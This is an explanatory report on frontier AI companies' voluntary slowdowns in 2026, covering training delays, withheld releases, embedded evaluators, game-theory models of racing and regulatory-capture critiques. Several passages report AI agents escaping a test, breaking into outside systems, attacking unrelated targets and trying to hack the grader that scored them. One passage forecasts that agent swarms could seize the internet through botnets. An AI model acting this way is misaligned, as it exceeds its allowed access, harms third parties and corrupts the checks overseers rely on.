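# Voluntary restraint by AI companies: motives, market rewards and effects on regulation

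## What AI companies hold back, and why holding back alone is hard

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In 2026 several of them announced limits on their own work that no law required. They put off training, kept finished models from the public, agreed to let outsiders inspect their work and asked governments for rules. The companies call much of this "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

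The announcements followed a summer of security incidents involving AI models. According to Business Standard, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours.

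These companies have stayed in an expensive race. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In October it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares, and warned there that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the core business plan in that prospectus to be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, so it is not obvious why the company has also announced that it is slowing down.

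### Five kinds of restraint

A company can delay training. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it had moved pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company can also withhold or restrict a release, as OpenAI did in late September 2026 when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists that episode among the year's safety scares. Finally, a company can restrict its own use of a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experiment Anthropic announced on 30 November. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research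 meant to make later models more capable.

The other two kinds involve outsiders. A company can submit to scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. A company can also ask for laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei urged the US government to require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

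Withholding a release and delaying training affect a company's sales and model development differently. A company that withholds a release loses sales, and Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. But the company can keep improving the withheld model, which is why ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing at all. A company that delays training can keep selling its existing models, but its next ones arrive later.

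Delaying internal use of a new model slows research. A two-week delay may be trivial, but it could be a noticeable handicap when AI is speeding up development. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Outside scrutiny requires companies to give up some secrecy. Mowshowitz complains (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) that the laboratories have not granted full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. A company gives up almost nothing on the day it asks for legislation.

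### Alone, on condition, or together

Restraint is unilateral when a company holds back regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic described its promise on embedded evaluators in those terms, and it also delayed training without waiting for other companies to do the same.

Restraint is conditional when a company will hold back only if its rivals do the same. Mowshowitz finds this position in Anthropic's prospectus, which says the company will accept the evaluators on its own but that further pacing has to cover the whole industry. The weakness is that if every company promises to slow down once the others do, they all keep their promises without slowing down. Tech Trenches made this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge, from June, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

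Coordinated restraint means that companies agree on a common limit and all keep to it. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026. He would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next small piece of text (lower is better). Developers would commit not to pass a given level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expected OpenAI to get a "reality check" when it tried to get everyone to sign, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

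People inside the companies describe the difficulty similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to the statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories apply.

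### A game with two companies

A small game with invented numbers shows where the pressure comes from. Two companies, A and B, each choose to race or to pace without knowing what the other will choose. A higher number is better for the company that gets it.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| **A races** | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

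If B paces, A gets 6 for pacing and 9 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for pacing and 4 for racing. A does better by 3 if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, and a sincere speech by A's chief executive would not change the payoffs.

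A government could change these payoffs by charging any company that races a penalty of 4. Racing alone would then bring 5, against 6 for pacing, and racing against a racer would bring 0, against 1 for pacing. Pacing would be the better choice either way, as it would be under any penalty above 3, because racing gains a company 3 when there is no penalty. Both companies would pace, so neither would pay the penalty, and each would get 6 instead of 4. A penalty of 2 would leave them worse off than no penalty, since both would still race and each would keep only 2. A penalty of 4 on A alone would lead A to pace while B raced, leaving A with 1 and B with 9. A company can therefore consistently want a rule for everybody and refuse to bind itself first.

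If customers, recruits or investors favoured the pacing company by more than 3, the companies would pace even without a legal penalty.

Restraint is easier to sustain when the companies play repeatedly and B answers a breach by racing from then on. A company that races while B paces gains 3 in that round, but then gets 4 instead of 6 in each later one. After two later rounds, it has lost more than it gained. If B takes two rounds to notice, the company gains 6, and the breach becomes a net loss only in the fourth later round, since the first three just cancel the gain. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay, which is the practical case for them. Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The same reasoning is also a reason to worry about recursive self-improvement, because a company that expects one burst of progress to settle the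 race has less reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

So far the game assumes that each company cares only about its own position. Suppose instead that A fears an accident so much that racing ahead alone is worth only 5 to it, rather than 9. A will now pace if B paces (6 against 5) but will still race if B races (4 against 1). A's restraint is sincere but conditional on B's. Because B may still value racing alone at 9, A asks for a rule that binds B.

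A scheming company would ask for the same rule as a sincere one. Even with the original payoffs, which give safety no weight, a binding penalty raises each company's payoff from 4 to 6. The proposer benefits further if the rule burdens a rival more than itself. Because both kinds of company would write much the same essay and back much the same bill, an observer can infer very little about a company's sincerity from the request alone.

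The same reasoning weakens a popular test of sincerity. On the night of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning regulation that has come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. But a refusal would not show that, because the sincere company in the game also declines to pace alone against a racing rival, which would drop its payoff from 4 to 1. Slowing down alone, with a sacrifice outsiders can verify, is better evidence of sincerity, because a purely scheming company has less reason to do it. The game also leaves out smaller acts of restraint, such as a six-week delay, that a company can make and still stay in the race.

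### The companies in the race

A company's risk in pausing depends on how close its rivals are and how much money it has to earn back. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind. It thinks the gap would be about twice that if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely, and it concludes that a US slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, and since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, a total that could nearly double with cancellable and planned contracts. It is due to spend up to $120.5 billion with a competitor, SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic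 AI risks to humanity*. Google and Meta, both long listed, have advertising businesses to cushion a bad year. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, went public on 12 June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI and owes its computing bills whether or not business is good, so a lost quarter would hurt it more than it would hurt Google.

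### Motive and effect

Arguments about these companies tend to confuse why a company holds back with what happens as a result. A company might delay training to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, only because a thief might sell them to a rival. That motive is commercial, but the world is still a little safer if the protection works. Another company might make a sincere promise that reassures lawmakers, who then drop a bill that would have bound its less careful competitors. The effect of that promise may well be bad, despite the good motive.

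Critics can accept that Anthropic is sincere about AI risk and still object to the result. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it", disagreeing with Sacks's charge at the time that the company was running a regulatory capture strategy. He also cites the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but thinks the company does harm anyway, because a worried company that keeps building makes it acceptable for anybody to build. Shapira's objection doesn't depend on what Amodei privately believes. Sacks's charge could also be true even if measured risk fell, since a company can do some good while pursuing an advantage.

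There are four possible explanations for the companies' behaviour. They may be holding back because they believe the danger is real and hope their example will raise the standard for everyone. They may be trying to raise their rivals' costs through rules that burden competitors more than themselves. They may be presenting as choices what they could not have avoided, such as delays caused by security failures or by models not yet fit for release. Or they may hope that enough self-regulation will make government regulation less likely or less strict.

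## The case that restraint is prudence and raises the industry's standard

Amodei says his company holds back because AI has become dangerous enough to justify going slower, and because a careful company at the front of the field can make its rivals more careful. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's middle way as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

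People in the AI industry had asked for a slowdown before Amodei's September essay. Amodei himself signed the employees' letter in July, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter, which was specifically about automated AI development. Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Anthropic partly answered that last complaint by committing to one of the proposals in Amodei's essay without waiting for anyone else.

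### Why slow down now

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. If left unchecked, that process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. The damage was minimal, but he worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

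That is a bold forecast. The evidence is better for his narrower claim that every company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and mostly hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's own Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

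Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so researchers could learn little from them about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend and value. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment.

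According to this argument, the value of a delay depends entirely on what the company does with the time. Postponing a training run does not improve safety if the company spends those weeks preparing its next product.

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.
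2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access, which *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported as permanent. Amodei is unusually frank about why he wants outsiders. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

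### The measures of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September plan into proposals for a law and listed what Anthropic was already doing. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (Gupta) summarises the five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training or deploying powerful models. Government-approved testers and outside auditors could block an unsafe system. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would slow recursive self-improvement. Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable systems unless they met safety standards that matched those capabilities.

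Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on liability but doubts that anyone knows how to write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

The pretraining delay is the best-known of Anthropic's own measures. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company may extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

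The staff transfers are the best sign of how Anthropic means to use the time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others are to follow, including several senior leaders. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks these moves make the announcement more than a delay. A company interested only in winning would hurt its own chances by moving its model builders to other work, so the transfers are better evidence of sincerity than the essay, provided they happen as described.

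Anthropic has also held back general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that flag misuse, improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" of postponing launches. The hold is recent, though, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and, for vetted organisations only, Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

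Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he proposes a waiting period to set a limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, with safety research exempt.

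Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

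Both totals assume that research stops during each wait, but it would continue with the company's older models. As a hypothetical example, if the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the old model would do in 14 days what the new one could do in about 11.7, so a 14-day wait would delay research by a little over two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay would be seven days. With a 90-day wait, the delays would be 15 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is a modest help, and slows research more as AI takes over more of the work. That fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. It also means that Anthropic's own version slows the company very little for now.

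Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and describes the voluntary actions as a whole as "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He does not present them as permanent commitments, and Anthropic can end the training delay and the release hold when it judges itself ready.

### How a race to the top would work

Even if these measures make Anthropic's own models safer, its rivals could still build dangerous ones. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which he says means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting something like market pressure spread it. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

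Amodei's main example is recruitment. When Anthropic adopts a practice that outsiders can see, some candidates with offers from several companies choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

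In the two-company game, such pressure can replace a legal penalty only if it is worth more than 3 points. Suppose that recruits and customers who care about safety leave a racing company for a pacing one and take 4 points with them. Each company then does better to pace, getting 6 points instead of 5 if its rival paces and 5 instead of 4 if its rival races. Pressure worth less than 3 points would not make either company pace, but it may still spread a practice that costs a company much less than pacing does.

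The economic argument is older than Anthropic. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies already have reasons to build safe systems. Customers avoid products that harm them, a company with a bad reputation loses sales, and liability law can make a careless company pay damages. But they also warned that competition could still lead companies to invest too little in safety, so they looked for conditions that make cooperation easier. Most of these correspond to a payoff in the game. Cooperation is easier if the payoff is higher than 6 for pacing together, higher than 1 for pacing alone, lower than 9 for racing alone, or lower than 4 for racing together. It also helps if each company trusts the other to pace. Amodei's recruits would lower the 9 and raise the 1. A frightening accident could lower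 the 4 by convincing both companies that a race would end badly for them.

There are reasons to doubt the recruitment story. The only account of it here is Amodei's, and he doesn't say how many candidates were involved or how many practices were copied. Becoming interested in a practice is also not the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but suspects that it can mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic is proud of. The companies they reject may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

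The mechanism also depends on Anthropic's reputation among people who worry about AI risk, which has suffered. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If such people stop choosing Anthropic, its rivals lose a reason to imitate it.

### What rivals have copied

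The clearest case of imitation is the commitment to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI made after Anthropic. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment from both companies, though he complains about the access they have granted so far. Several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump later that month, and Amodei says it advocated similar steps across the industry.

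Anthropic's example probably mattered here, but the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI good reason to offer outsiders a closer look regardless of what Anthropic did. The accord is not a pure case of companies copying one another either, since a president was asking them to sign. Nobody has shown that either company lost recruits or customers over evaluators, and that evidence would be needed to distinguish a race to the top from a common response to the same scare.

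OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is harder to call imitation. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published two principles for the industry on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The second closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle for legislation. But People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that the proposal builds on an essay Pachocki had published eight days earlier, so at least part of it came before Amodei's second essay.

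OpenAI did announce one action of its own with the principles. It will publish its models' progress on perplexity over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. The limits remain vague, and Tech Trenches complains that the post gives no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Altman admitted that the details were vague. In the post on X that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, he also called his stance "not a natural position for me to be excited about". If he means it, the heads of two rival companies have moved towards the same view, though this does not show that one followed the other.

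Google seems to be the counterexample. Freedom Bunker reports that it released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

Google kept selling new models through the autumn, as Anthropic did. These releases are weak evidence of whether Google slowed its training or internal research, where pacing would have to happen, but they don't suggest that it was under pressure to match Anthropic's caution.

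The practice that spread fastest was therefore a promise of access, which does not require a company to delay training its next model. Neither Nolan nor Gupta mentions a rival that has copied the six-week delay or the 14-day wait, but both wrote as the news broke, too early for much imitation to show. If the theory is right, some rival should feel pressure to match these more demanding measures over the following months.

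### Does leading the race also speed it up?

Anthropic's strategy requires it to build models good enough that rivals pay attention. Mowshowitz objects that a company which races to superintelligence in order to set the standard encourages others to copy some of its safety practices but also to race harder. That might be worthwhile if the standard were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's is still woefully inadequate and that the resulting precautions won't be sufficient by the end of the race.

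Amodei concedes much of this, calling it "a real tension" that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He defends the company on its record, which he admits includes many mistakes. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The chief example is Mythos, which the company held back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

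Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but finds it deeply disappointing at other times. The record supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but doesn't show that they slowed the field more than Anthropic's models sped it up.

Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds that if a company can raise standards from second place, or from a shared first, it has less need to push the frontier forward. So they disagree about how much more influence a company gains by being first, and how much faster the frontier moves as a result.

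In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley offers a rough calculation. Suppose there is about an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and only 60 percent if any other company does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, because another company would build it instead.

The comment leaves out how likely Anthropic is to get there first. If the chance is one half, staying in the race gives overall odds of 70 percent, against 60 percent if Anthropic stops. Suppose, though, that Anthropic's presence makes every company hurry and lowers each one's odds by 10 points. Staying in then gives 60 percent, the same as stopping. If instead Anthropic's example raises its rivals' odds from 60 to 65 percent and its presence hurries nobody, staying in gives 72.5 percent. Reasonable people can choose numbers that favor either side,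 since nobody has measured the effect of Anthropic's example or of its speed.

Häggström rejects this kind of bargaining. He holds that a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He supports a proposal that its advocates call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander opposes it, and Mowshowitz has defended it against him. The calculation above assumes that the rivals' odds stay the same if Anthropic stops. SURA's supporters can argue that a leading company that shut down its frontier work and said why might frighten governments into acting, and so improve those odds.

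Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be built safely, or how he would discover he was wrong in time to keep that promise.

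## The case that restraint is a way to burden rivals

Amodei expects some of Anthropic's practices to spread because its rivals will want to match them. He also wants Congress to require them, and a law would make rivals pay to comply whether or not they wanted to match Anthropic. His critics think he wants the law in order to impose that expense on rivals.

### Who makes the charge

JD Vance, the US vice president, made a mild version of this case on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and did not explain what any of them hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*.

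Sacks made two more specific accusations in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. First, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and want antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Members of a cartel all profit by holding back together. Some subscribers have since taken the cartel claim to court, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Second, he told the two companies to stop pretending that they need evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". This accusation is that they would use a safety rule to harm other developers.

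In August he had attacked the idea of testing models before release, saying that Amodei and Hassabis were behind a plan for an AI version of FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulatory body. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the plan "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected it to slow American developers horribly and to end in "pure regulatory capture".

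Start-up founders worry that some companies cannot afford to wait in the queue. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued after the November essay that rules for laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. In July Sacks took up a slightly different complaint from developers of open models, whose weights anybody can download and modify, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports. American start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Sacks said that if Washington treated such models as tainted by stolen intellectual property, it would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

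Chinese state media made the same charge about whole countries. China Daily described the agreement among Amodei, Altman and Musk as "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", in an editorial quoted by The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. It said the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The Global Times, another state-backed paper, wrote of "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that cheap open Chinese models threaten Anthropic's business and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect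 it (People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

These critics have their own interests. The state papers belong to the Chinese government, whose companies would be hurt by the export controls Amodei supports, and Sacks invests in technology companies. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, so Beijing shares at least one of the worries it accuses Amodei of exploiting. The critics could still be right, and economists have described the mechanism for decades.

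### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as something that an industry demands and politicians supply. Control over who may enter the business is worth more to the industry than a subsidy, because new companies would arrive to share the subsidy. US airlines are the standard example. The Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years, a record that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites in its case against Anthropic.

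Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at US regulatory agencies, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules find public support. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers quietly profited while the Baptists supplied the moral argument. Neither group has to lie for this to work, and the Baptists may even be right about drink.

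Yandle's two groups are separate, but a single AI company can contain both. Its alignment researchers may want compulsory testing because they fear an accident, while its finance department may like the burden that testing puts on competitors. Proof of either motive would therefore not rule out the other.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might prefer this strategy to a price war. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money at once and may never earn it back. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor sells less or charges more, and the company gains customers straight away without having to drive anybody out of the market. It can even accept higher costs itself, as long as they hurt the competitor more.

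Let *c* be what the rule costs the incumbent and *g* the extra profit it earns because its rivals are weaker. The incumbent profits from the rule if *g* is greater than *c*.

If Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly and a widening lead, their rivals have few customers left to lose, so *g* is small and this condition is hard to meet. The motive is more plausible if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because he then has more to gain. He also has more to gain if, as Tom's Hardware reports, many users have been moving to cheaper models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

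### A compliance cost of $50 million

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 10 percent for a company with $500 million. If both had a profit margin of 10 percent before the rule, the large company would lose one hundredth of its profit and the small one would lose all of it.

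If the large company keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers its $50 million by winning $125 million of sales from weakened rivals, which is a quarter of one percent of its own revenue. If it has ten rivals with $500 million in sales each, it needs to take 2.5 percent of their combined sales. The rivals could plausibly lose that much, since the rule has just wiped out their profits.

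Lawmakers can exempt companies that earn less than $500 million, with these results:

| Annual revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |
| $499 million | about 10% | nothing |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% |
| $2 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption fully protects the typical start-up, but not companies with $500 million or $2 billion in sales, which are the challengers most likely to threaten an incumbent soon. A company whose sales grow by $1 million, from $499 million to $500 million, also takes on a $50 million bill, so its owners might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell to a larger company.

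But the exemption also makes the scheme less profitable. If the only rival that still bears the cost earns $2 billion, the incumbent has to take more than 6 percent of that rival's sales to break even, compared with 2.5 percent of the sales of ten burdened companies.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million of revenue. Companies above it have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American rules. That is much cheaper than a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before the US House of Representatives, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. These figures come from Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*,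 which criticises the bill. For a company with $5 billion of revenue, the invented cost of $50 million would be 1 percent of revenue. That is ten times the share a company with $50 billion would pay, but it would hardly keep anybody out of a business that takes $10 billion to enter.

### Whom each proposal would burden

**Licensed testing** comes closest to what the start-up founders complain about. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that a government agency or an authorised private organisation should test every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could then block the release of models whose risks it found unacceptable. Because the threshold depends on the model and not on the developer's revenue, a start-up that spends its investors' money on one very large training run would need the same test as Anthropic, with no sales to pay for it.

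The wait for an assessment may matter more than the fee. Amuse on X compares the problem to bridge inspection in a country with three qualified inspectors and nine months between appointments, where the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently anticipated this problem, since the bill would have a congressional watchdog examine the supply of assessors every year. A nine-month wait would also severely hurt Anthropic, which has been earning most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Among the large companies, Google could probably withstand a long wait best.

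Testers would also have reason to be stricter with open models before release. Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release as well as block it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a better explanation of why Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor than the column's own remark that audits are a fixed cost. The column reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, and $50 million is less than a thousandth of that.

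Companies that host embedded evaluators would have to spend some money and give up a good deal of secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit them, so a law requiring it would add little to their burden but a lot to that of a company that has made no such promise. Early adopters often gain this way when a voluntary practice becomes compulsory. The advantage shrinks if the law demands fuller access than the two companies have granted so far.

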